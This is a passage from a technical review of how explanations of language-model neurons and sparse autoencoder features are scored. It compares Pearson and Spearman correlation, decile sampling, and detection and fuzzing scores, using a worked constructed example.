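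A year later, Gao and colleagues used this neuron in their work on large autoencoders to argue that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall". They expected the failure to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific. Calculations for the constructed "stop" feature support this expectation. If the feature fired on 10 tokens in a million instead of 100, the score of "the word 'stop'" would fall from 0.32 to 0.10 on all text but would still average about 0.97 on top-and-random samples.

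EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same criticism in a 2024 blog post. An explanation of such a feature could be too broad, such as "stop" in any context, or too narrow, such as "stop" only after "don't" when the feature also fires after "won't". The post describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall.

The top-and-random sample mainly tests whether an explanation covers a unit's strongest activations. An explanation that misses most of the weak ones has poor recall, but the score will usually not reflect this. This may partly explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low recall among high-scoring explanations, since its test looked for activations across a whole corpus.

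Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision directly but found that this took an extremely large amount of compute with GPT-4 as the simulator. They instead used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, whose explanations are short token patterns with wildcards rather than English descriptions. Checking such patterns against a large amount of text takes much less compute. For each of up to 16 random firings, the method finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the firing, that still activates the feature at half the original strength or more. It then replaces earlier tokens with padding to test which ones matter. The explanation of one feature they show has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and that of another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

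These patterns can express much less than an English sentence, so a low value may only mean that no token pattern fits. But the test improves on a top-and-random sample by measuring recall on another 16 firings chosen at random from all the feature's firings. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the strongest few features on each token and set the rest to zero, had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU autoencoders with the same number of features and similar sparsity. Their precision was slightly worse, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. Gao and colleagues conclude that TopK autoencoders have fewer spurious firings. A test restricted to the strongest firings would probably have missed this difference, since TopK mostly removes small activations.

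### Finding the right text and finding the right token

Pooling ten texts into one correlation has a further consequence. A simulator can gain by finding the right tokens within a text, but it can also gain by giving higher predictions to every token in texts where the unit is more active. Chen's October 2026 preprint separates these two contributions. Write each activation as the average for its text plus a deviation from that average, and do the same for the predictions. The deviations in each text add up to zero, so products of an average and a deviation cancel out when summed over the text. What remains is exactly

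$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between text averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The within-text correlation $r_w$ compares the true and predicted deviations from each text's average, and the between-text correlation $r_b$ compares the true and predicted text averages, weighted by text length.

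If a predictor gives every token in a text the same value, its predictions don't vary within the text, so $\hat\eta$ is 1 and the term with $r_w$ disappears. Its score is then $r_b\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. The score reaches $\eta$ if the predictor gives each text its true average activation, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same text.

Chen computed this value for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release and compared it with several predictors on the same texts. The predictors included Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text, and an open model with 8 billion parameters. The averages over the 400 neurons were as follows.

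| Predictor | Average pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| The true average activation of each text | 0.288 |
| 1 on the five top texts, 0 on the random ones | 0.227 |
| Jev, with GPT-4's explanations | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's published simulations | 0.160 |
| Open 8-billion-parameter simulator | 0.125 |
| Jev, with explanations shuffled between neurons | 0.017 |

Marking the five top texts, without using an explanation or looking for the right tokens, scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. This was possible because OpenAI's files list the top texts first. A score of around 0.2 on a top-and-random sample could therefore come entirely from distinguishing top texts from random ones.

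GPT-4 seems to have earned most of its score by finding tokens within texts rather than by telling the texts apart. Its simulator never saw the order of the texts, and it had to find the right ones from the explanation. Chen's averages for GPT-4 are 0.143 for $r_w$, 0.270 for $r_b$ and 0.296 for $\hat\eta$. Putting them into the formula gives roughly 0.13 for the within-text part and 0.02 for the between-text part. These estimates are crude because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. The real between-text part is probably larger than 0.02, since the same shortcut gives only about half of the between-text gap that Chen measured between Jev and GPT-4.

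The decomposition is more useful for comparing simulators. Jev's lead over GPT-4 was 0.037, of which 0.027 came from differences between texts and 0.010 from differences within them. The pooled scores alone don't show that most of this lead comes from separating the texts more sharply, and that Jev is only slightly better at working out which words activate a neuron.

These results warrant caution. The preprint has a single author, the neurons belong to a model from 2019, the GPT-4 simulations date from 2023, and Chen devised the five-text rule after seeing the data. The predictor with the true averages uses information no simulator could have, so 0.288 is a ceiling for text-level prediction, not a standard a simulator should meet. The formula is a standard decomposition, and these limitations don't affect it.

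The number of tokens a unit fires on also affects how much of the score can come from telling texts apart. If a unit is either on or off, and fires on one of the 64 tokens in each top text and none in the random texts, $\eta$ is only 0.09. The unit would have to fire on about ten tokens per top text for $\eta$ to reach 0.29, which is close to the average for Chen's neurons. Telling texts apart can usually contribute less to the score for sparse features. Chen found an average $\eta$ of 0.166 on 49 autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, each tested on five passages where it fired and five random passages. Jev scored 0.331 on these features, of which 0.285 came from differences within texts and 0.045 from differences between them. As features become sparser, false alarms and missed weak activations are therefore likely to distort the score more than differences between texts.

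## What weak activations contain, and whether they matter

A score that gives little weight to weak activations misses something only if those activations are meaningful or affect the model's behavior. The evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, and much of it concerns neurons, which are active far more often than autoencoder features.

### Patterns in the strongest examples

People usually guess what a neuron does by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable these guesses are. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For randomly chosen neurons in its last layer, they listed the ten sentences in each collection with the highest activations. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most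 strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. Its top sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators read such lists without knowing which contained random sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 lists for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A clear theme in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for that theme.

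The disagreement here is between collections of text, but it is connected to levels of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for every pair of collections and found that only 38% of the pairs had overlapping ranges. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. Pooling two such collections would remove one of the patterns from the top ten, though it would still exist at lower activations.

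### The lower range of a vision neuron

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) examined the lower activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on labelled photographs from ImageNet. For a few example neurons, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight equal intervals and calculated what share of the images in each interval belonged to each category.

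Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing in the upper steps and to dogs and similar animals in the lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different strengths. Earlier methods that explain only the top images describe neuron 136 as a snow neuron and miss the dogs. This is a sizable omission because the lower steps contain far more images than the upper ones. The examples show that what a neuron responds to can change as its activation falls, but they don't show how many neurons this applies to.

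To find out whether the lower activations matter to the classifier, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero and measured the effect on every image. The effect $I(x)$ on image $x$ is the average of the change in accuracy and the change in loss (the classifier's training error), each as a fraction of the model's total. The share that comes from the strongest fraction $\beta$ of images is

$$\mathrm{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{strongest } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all images}} |I(x)|}$$

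If every image mattered equally, this share would simply be $\beta$.

| Images counted, strongest first | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

One of the earlier explanation methods uses 15 images per neuron, which account for about 0.25% of the neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the effect is spread quite evenly over all inputs. That is fair for the first layer but less so for the last block, where 10% of the images account for 40% of the effect.

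Anthropic's Templeton and colleagues seem to claim the opposite, that the largest activations have the most impact on a model's behaviour. Both claims can be true, because a few images can each have a large effect and still contribute little to the total. In ResNet-50, each of the top 15 images has about nine times the average effect, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the combined effect of a large dataset.

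These percentages don't apply to sparse autoencoder features. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on inputs where its activation is already zero, and a sparse feature's activation is zero on almost all inputs. In the 10,000-token example, the 20 peaks are the strongest 0.2% of tokens. If the effect of a firing is proportional to its activation, they account for 71% of the total effect, compared with 1.5% for the same fraction of images in ResNet-50. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, they account for 96%.

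The Pearson correlation weights activations roughly by their squares. In a one-layer language model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is close to proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. In larger models, this is only a plausible approximation. If the effect is proportional, the strong activations account for 71% of it but 96% of the weight in the correlation, while the 80 weak activations account for 29% of the effect and only 4% of the weight.

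### Explaining the whole range with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is an explanation with numbers in it, such as "3 × dog + 1 × pet" (the weights here are invented). A separate model, which matches images with text, estimates the probability that each concept is present in an image. The predicted activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $c_i$ is a concept and $w_i$ its weight. The method chooses at most ten concepts per neuron and sets the weights to minimize the squared error over the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng prefer this to an earlier approach that divides the range into five parts and writes a separate logical formula for each, because the result has 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways.

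The weighted-sum explanations were scored by simulation on 10,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, without favouring the strongest activations. Their average correlation for neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 was 0.377. Three earlier methods, which concentrate on high activations, scored 0.187, 0.124 and 0.092. On four other classifiers, the weighted sums scored between 0.22 and 0.50 and beat the earlier methods each time. A second test puts the simulated activations into the classifier in place of the real ones. A perfect result scores 1, and predicting the average activation every time scores 0. The weighted sums scored only 0.073 on this test, and the best earlier method scored 0.022.

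The higher correlations may not be due to the lower range, because the weighted sums had other advantages. They could use several concepts, while the earlier explanations used one, and their weights were fitted to the neuron's activations on other images. Comparing the explanations on weakly activating images alone would be more informative.

For the 10,000-token example, the matching explanation would be "10 × Golden Gate Bridge + 1 × other landmarks", which would score 1. With weights of 5 and 1, it would score 0.98. Explanation A, which leaves out the other landmarks, also scores 0.98. So an explanation that includes strengths can describe this feature completely, but the Pearson correlation gives little reason to prefer it.

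### Relevance by activation level in language models

To test whether a language feature keeps its meaning at low activations, researchers have to decide for many tokens whether the concept is present. In 2023, Anthropic researchers studied concepts that a program can recognise, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, in a small one-layer model. The results were clearest for the Arabic feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. It made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where its activation was above 5.

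Only 25% of the weakest firings were on Arabic, but that is about 190 times Arabic's share of the text as a whole, so even these firings are far from random.

The recognising program can also be wrong. A DNA feature from the same model often fired where the program found no DNA. In nearly all the cases the researchers checked, the text was DNA, which the program had missed because it was too strict about spaces and punctuation.

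One of the researchers also rated 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the top examples, he rated text from up to 11 evenly spaced activation levels, 412 samples in all. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Text from higher levels fitted the proposed meanings better than text from lower ones. The team's automated score, a rank correlation, also used text from the whole range.

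Most concepts are too abstract for a simple program to recognise. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and checked some of the grades by hand. The grades were:

- 0: the explanation has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the text.
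- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

The strongest activations got consistently high grades, and the grades fell as activation weakened. Some of the text at weaker activations was still related to the feature's subject. One of the four features, for brain science, also responded to psychology and philosophy. A feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, a connection that is tenuous at best.

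Bolukbasi's annotators found a pattern in about one in seven lists of random sentences, so any study that looks for themes in weakly activating text risks finding ones that aren't there. The figures for Arabic are less vulnerable to this problem because they can be compared with a base rate. These four examples were hand-picked, so the decline may look different for a typical feature. Templeton and colleagues also report that randomly chosen features are more specific than neurons.

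They were not very worried about the low grades because they expected very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful". They had also found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. The small increase in error is weak evidence that these activations are meaningless, though, because removing small values adds little squared error whether or not they mean anything.

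### Fifty features checked by hand

More recently, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked ordinary features instead of showpieces, in a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme. They took the first 50 features of an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma models, and compared each with its explanation from Delphi, EleutherAI's library for explaining and scoring features. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one of the researchers' criteria.

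Only some of these problems involve weak activations. Seven explanations were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute to giving explainers only the strongest examples, without weaker activations or counterexamples. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

They also report that the strongest activations often looked clean and suggested one pattern, while the lower ones looked different and much noisier. Those lower activations made up more than 98% of all firings. If they are mostly noise, a yes/no score is also flawed, because it counts each of them as much as one of the strongest.

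Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi's explanations of 27 features with explanations by human experts, who tried to cover the whole range of activations. The human explanations scored 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations were more accurate, but that the qualifications needed to cover the weak activations confused the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

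One of their examples supports this. Delphi's explanation, "the phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human explanation also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Delphi's high score means very few of the test texts can have contained a firing that "so far" did not cover, so the extra phrases could hardly have helped. But the human explanation also covers "so far", so the extra phrases should not have lowered its score this much, and the scoring model presumably misapplied the explanation.

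In another example, a human explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5%, which is worse than guessing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Confusion alone should produce a score close to that of guessing, so the explanation may have been wrong about most of the texts in the test.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low scores as weak evidence that the features themselves are the problem, because many have no single-sentence description that fits all their firings. The best explanations averaged 77% for features whose activation is spread over many different tokens and 92% for features dominated by one token. Each group had only five features, so the difference is at most suggestive.

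### Three readings of a weak firing

A weak activation can reflect a second meaning, a milder case of the same concept, or interference from other features. The weak activations in the landmark example could be any of the three. Explanation A would score 0.98 in each case because the numbers are the same, but the score it should get would differ a lot.

Suppose first that the 80 weak activations are on chess openings. The feature then has a second meaning, as neuron 136 does with dogs, and "the Golden Gate Bridge" is wrong for four out of five activations. A fair score has to include enough weak activations and give them substantial weight, for instance by scoring each range of activation separately. A's F1 score of 0.33 is closer to a fair score than 0.98 is.

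If the weak activations are on other landmarks, they may be weaker cases of the same concept. The feature could respond to how closely something resembles the bridge, or to how confident the model is that the text is about the bridge. The best explanation would then be "landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge". A fair score would reward this explanation for covering the weak activations and for ranking them below the strongest ones, whereas a yes/no score measures only the coverage.

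Interference occurs because the directions of different features are not quite at right angles, so a strong firing of one feature can register weakly in another. If two directions have an overlap of 0.1 and one feature fires at 10, it adds 1 to the other's input, which could be enough to produce one of the 80 weak activations. If interference does produce them, no description of the feature's own concept could account for them, and a fair score would leave them out. With those 80 activations set to zero, explanation A scores 1.00 and B, which still predicts them, falls to 0.45. A yes/no score that keeps them ranks B above A.

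The readings lead to different expectations, which researchers could test.

| Test | Second meaning | Milder case | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weakly activating texts | A clear subject, unrelated to the peaks | A subject close to the peaks | Whatever the overlapping features respond to |
| Set only the weak firings to zero | The model predicts text on the second subject less well | It predicts related text less well | Little change, or better predictions |
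| Train another autoencoder on the same model | The same subject, perhaps as a feature of its own | The same subject | Weak firings on different texts |

Reading the texts is the easiest way to test whether weak activations are interference or a second meaning, but it can't settle the question. If most of the interference comes from one overlapping feature, the weakly activating texts will share a clear subject and look like a second meaning. A relevance grade of 0 is ambiguous in the same way. Grades of 1 and 2 are more useful, since they suggest a milder or related case of what the explanation describes.

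Setting the weak activations to zero is a better test, provided that it records whether the model gets better or worse. Interference can have real effects too. Templeton and colleagues point out that it may make it harder for the model to activate a feature on the right examples. Oikarinen and Weng's measure adds up the sizes of effects and ignores their sign, so it shows that the lower activations affect ResNet-50 but not whether they help or hurt it.

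In the 2023 Anthropic work, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script even where the feature was about half as strong as in its top examples. This argues against interference at that level, but half strength is not a weak activation. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a second model, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, and found a very similar Arabic feature that was cleaner at the lowest activations. Some of the first feature's stray activations therefore probably reflect that particular model or autoencoder more than any concept related to Arabic.

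Counting the concepts within each activation range would help detect second meanings. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues take a step towards this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, with a score for how well the activations for different concepts separate. They use it to compare autoencoders with the underlying models. The score requires texts with known concepts, so it can detect only the second meanings that someone has labelled.

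Weak activations probably contain a mixture of second meanings, related cases and unrelated text, in proportions that depend on the unit and on how weak the activations are. Second meanings are well documented in neurons. In the few features that researchers have graded closely, mid-range activations include many related cases, and those just above zero include the most unrelated text. No published study seems to have estimated these proportions across a large random sample of features. Without such estimates, either giving weak activations full weight in a score or leaving them out relies on a guess about what they contain.

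## Anthropic's rank correlation

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), the Anthropic team that studied the Arabic feature, also built an automated score meant to cover weak activations. They kept OpenAI's method of explaining and simulating but changed the test texts and the formula. They point out that, for sparse features, a sample of top and random texts only tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero, so they took examples from the whole range of activation strengths. They also compared the simulated and actual activations by Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, but they don't explain this choice.

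### Sixty examples of nine tokens

For each feature, the team divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 13 evenly spaced intervals. Each example was a selected token with the four tokens on either side. Claude 2 wrote the explanation from 49 examples. Then, in a new conversation, it predicted the activations in 60 others.

| Kind of example | For explaining | For scoring |
|---|---|---|
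| Top interval | 10 | 6 |
| The 12 lower intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The team also gave Claude, as the explainer, the interval each example came from and the next tokens the feature makes more or less likely. As the simulator, Claude received the explanation and the 60 examples in shuffled order, and predicted each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 9, for a total of 540 predictions per feature. The team had put the true activations on the same scale.

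The intervals have equal widths, so a heavy-tailed feature has most of its firings in the lowest few, which still supply only two examples each. Strong firings are therefore overrepresented, but weak ones can't drop out of the sample as they do with OpenAI's mix.

The 20 examples of top tokens in other contexts are a test for false alarms. Take a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", at strengths spread over the whole range. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would be right about 30 firings and wrong about 20 other uses of "stop", and its Spearman correlation would be about 0.76. In the earlier calculation for a similar feature, a top-and-random sample gave this explanation an average of 0.98. (Both numbers are arithmetic on invented features.)

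### Features against neurons

Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. Bricken and colleagues show the rank correlations as histograms. They counted the score as zero when Claude predicted the same value, usually 0, for every token.

Anthropic does give numbers for a companion test, in which Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a feature or neuron makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

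Templeton and colleagues used the same approach on Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and simulator. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher on average.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, so that it no longer computed anything useful, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median automated score of these features was higher than that of features from the original model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, even in the weakest activation interval, which made them trivial to explain and predict. Among features not tied to one token, those from the original model scored higher. So a feature's high score can be accurate and still be little evidence of what the model has learned.

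The team also computed Pearson correlations on the same predictions, and reports that the distributions and conclusions were almost identical. This suggests that the advantage of features over neurons didn't depend on the formula. It doesn't follow that the two formulas would agree about rival explanations of one feature. Suppose that each of the 30 interval examples contains one firing, at the strength of its interval, and that the other examples contain none. The scores for two yes/no explanations would then be:

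| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 firings, no strengths | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Only the 18 firings above half the maximum | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Even on a sample spread over the whole range, Pearson correlation gives a higher score to the explanation that leaves out the lower half of that range. Claude predicted how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires, which would tend to bring the two formulas' scores closer together.

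### Reweighting toward ordinary text

Bricken and colleagues thought that scoring on random text alone would be the most principled approach. They took half of their examples from the intervals only to get a more accurate correlation, and they tried to undo the resulting bias with what they call importance scoring. A token from a random example gets a weight of 1. An example from an interval gets the weight

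$$w = \text{(share of all tokens on which the feature fires)} \times \text{(share of its firings in that interval)}$$

They then computed the Spearman correlation with these weights. Many features now scored close to zero, while neurons were less affected. The features typically fired on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so the random examples had nearly all the weight, and the features almost never fired on them. Bricken and colleagues conclude that this version favours overly restrictive explanations and penalises even a low rate of false alarms.

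The ten random examples contain only 90 tokens, so a single false alarm among them can greatly lower the score. Suppose that a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and the explanation covers every firing, but the simulator makes one false alarm in the 90 tokens. If the sample is weighted to match ordinary text, the firings together have 0.1% of the weight and the false alarm has 1.1%, so the score is about 0.29. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, it would be about 0.03. These scores would be right if the real false-alarm rate were 1%, but 90 tokens are far too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

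The weights also seem too small as printed, because they don't account for how many examples came from each interval. For a rare feature, 90 random tokens represent all the text where the feature is inactive, while two examples represent a lower interval, so each of those two should weigh about 45 times as much as the formula gives it. The 20 out-of-context examples, which were meant to detect false alarms, had the same weight as the top interval, so they hardly counted either.

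On the random examples, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. The reported 88% is hard to reconcile with such rare features, because a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 should be zero on 99.9% of tokens.

### Explanations A, B and C by rank

Spearman correlation reverses the order of explanations A and B on the 10,000-token example. The 9,900 silent tokens all have an activation of exactly zero, so they share the average of ranks 1 to 9,900, which is 4,950.5. The 80 weak activations share rank 9,940.5, and the 20 peaks share rank 9,990.5. A peak is ten times as strong as a weak activation but ranks only 50 places higher, while both rank about 5,000 places above the silent tokens.

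Explanation A, which covers only the peaks, falls from 0.98 to 0.45. B, which covers all the firings without their strengths, rises from 0.61 to 1.00, and C, which covers only the weak activations, rises from 0.19 to 0.89. Each firing now counts almost equally, so the score of a yes/no explanation is close to

$$r_s \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

This formula holds under rank correlation for any rare unit whose silent tokens are tied, whereas Pearson correlation required all of the unit's firings to be equally strong.

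Under rank correlation, the strengths of the firings barely affect the score. B scores 0.99999, so an explanation that also gave the strengths could gain at most 0.00001. This is only partly because firings are so rare in the example. If half of all tokens were firings, each of a different strength, a yes/no prediction would still score 0.93.

This is an improvement if the weak activations represent a second meaning, which A misses. But B gets a perfect score even if the weak activations are milder cases of the same concept. If they are interference, rank correlation gives them 80% of the weight.

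### Silence that isn't exactly zero

The calculation relied on 9,900 tied zeros. If each silent token instead had its own random value below 0.001, nothing of interest about the feature would change, and the Pearson correlations would stay the same to two decimals. But the silent tokens would occupy ranks 1 to 9,900 in a random order, which a prediction of zero for all of them can't match. B's Spearman correlation would fall to 0.17, even though B would still be right about every firing.

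For a yes/no prediction that is always right, when the unit fires on a fraction $q$ of tokens and the silent ones have no ties, the score is approximately

$$r_s \approx \sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

If a feature fires once per 1,000 tokens, perfect yes/no predictions would score 0.05. Oversampling the firings would raise that limit to only about 0.40 with 30 firings in 540 tokens, as in the Anthropic test.

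Noise in the predictions is about as harmful. Suppose the true activations are again exactly zero, but the simulator outputs slightly different values near zero on the tokens where it predicts essentially no activation.

| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman, exact zeros | Spearman, noisy activations | Spearman, noisy predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 20 peaks | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
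| B: all 100 firings, no strengths | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C: the 80 weak activations | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With noise in both series, B's score drops to about 0.03. The three explanations keep their order in the table. But on a sample of 640 tokens, chance alone typically moves a rank correlation by about 0.04, which is enough to hide the difference between B and C.

Both kinds of noise occur in practice. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU activation function, which turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zeros. OpenAI's simulator predicted a probability-weighted average, which is rarely exactly zero. Replacing Pearson with Spearman in OpenAI's original pipeline, with no other change, would therefore have produced a very poor score.

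The Anthropic version avoids most of this. Both the autoencoder and the one-layer model use ReLU, which gives exact zeros, and both series consist of whole numbers from 0 to 9. This scale is coarse, so if activations are rounded to the nearest step, any below about one-eighteenth of the maximum become zero. The constructed feature's weak activations, at a tenth of the maximum, would round to 1.

The software also has to give tied values their average rank. Textbooks often give a shortcut based on the difference $d$ between each token's two ranks:

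$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

This formula is exact only when there are no ties. On the 10,000-token example, it gives 0.99 both to explanation A and to an explanation that predicts no firing.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and found that Spearman correlation did poorly. They too attribute this to neurons being inactive on most inputs. They list the Anthropic score as a rank correlation on a top-and-random sample, which isn't quite right, since only six of its 60 examples came from the top interval.

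A rank correlation over all tokens is therefore usable if inactivity is exactly zero in both the real and simulated activations, and tied values get their average rank. If the unit or the simulator doesn't produce exact zeros, a threshold can, though someone has to choose it. The score then mostly measures whether the explanation predicts activity on the tokens where the unit fires and not on others.

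### Ranking only the firings

The order of strengths can have a score of its own. One number measures how well the explanation separates firings from silence, and a second is the Spearman correlation among the firings alone, where the silent tokens can't affect it. On the 10,000-token example, with F1 as the first number, the results are:

| Explanation | F1 on all tokens | Spearman among the 100 firings |
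|---|---|---|
| A: the 20 peaks | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B: all 100 firings, no strengths | 1.00 | no score |
| C: the 80 weak activations | 0.89 | −1.00 |
| Landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here the last explanation is clearly the best, though neither Pearson nor Spearman over all tokens makes this as clear. The second number needs enough firings from different parts of the range, and it would still increase if the simulator correctly ordered weak activations that are only interference.

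Neither *Towards Monosemanticity* nor *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports such a split. Both report a single correlation, which uses the first option, exact zeros with a coarse scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe two later tests that don't use graded predictions. In one, Claude sees examples that activate a feature and has to pick which of two nearly identical sentences also activates it. In the other, it sees examples for two features and has to decide which feature a new text is more likely to activate.

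Anthropic calculated accuracy on the sentence pairs both as a plain average and with each pair weighted by the feature's activation as a fraction of its maximum. If Claude recognised every peak of the constructed feature and guessed on every weak activation, its accuracy would be 60% by the plain average and 86% by the weighted one.

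## Scoring on every tenth of the activation range

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, dropped predicted activation strengths from their main scores. They treated an explanation as a classifier that should separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't. This takes far less computation than having a language model predict a number for every token, so they could test each explanation on 200 texts, whereas OpenAI had used ten. They drew half of the 200 in equal numbers from each tenth (decile) of the feature's activations, ranked by strength.

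### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the explanation and then five short texts in random order. For each text, it answers 1 if the text contains what the explanation describes and 0 if not. It doesn't have to find the tokens on which the feature fires. The score is the share of correct answers.

Fuzzing puts marks around the activating tokens in texts where the feature fires, and around randomly chosen tokens in texts where it doesn't. The scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation.

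The same explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the scorer could confirm that it was such a verb. Without marks, it had to predict which sentences activated the feature, and most English sentences contain such a verb. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognise a marked link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

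EleutherAI's 2024 blog post describes an earlier version of fuzzing with a harder task. It used seven activating texts from each decile, with the right tokens marked in five and the wrong ones in two. The scorer failed badly at spotting the wrong marks, even though they were on randomly chosen tokens.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model predicts all the activations in one pass and $18,700 if it writes them out token by token. The one-pass method needs token probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't supply.

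### Ten texts from each decile

The test set has ten texts from each decile and 100 texts in which the feature doesn't fire, all 32 tokens long. Each decile contains the same number of firings, whereas Anthropic's intervals have equal widths. Sampling equally from the deciles therefore gives the same mix of strengths as the feature's firings in general. The result resembles a random sample of firings, except that every decile is sure to be included.

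In the 10,000-token example, the lower eight deciles contain the weak activations and the upper two contain the peaks. Suppose each activating text contains one firing. The test then has 80 texts with a weak activation, 20 with a peak and 100 silent ones. Explanation A, which covers only the peaks, is right about 120 of the 200 texts and scores 0.60. B covers every firing and scores 1.00. C, which covers only the weak activations, scores 0.90. Because half of the texts are silent, the score is

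$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{recall} + \text{share of silent texts rejected})$$

An explanation that matches nothing still gets 0.50.

Paulo and colleagues changed both the sample and the formula, and both changes are necessary for the constructed feature. The table combines each sample with each formula. In the samples of strong texts, every activating text contains a peak.

| Test texts | Formula | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths | C: the weak activations |
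|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest and silent | Pearson | 1.00 | 1.00 | no score |
| Strongest and silent | Yes/no accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Every decile and silent | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Every decile and silent | Yes/no accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Adding 80 weak activations to the test barely lowers explanation A's Pearson correlation. Yes/no accuracy on strong texts alone doesn't measure whether A accounts for weak activations, because the test includes none.

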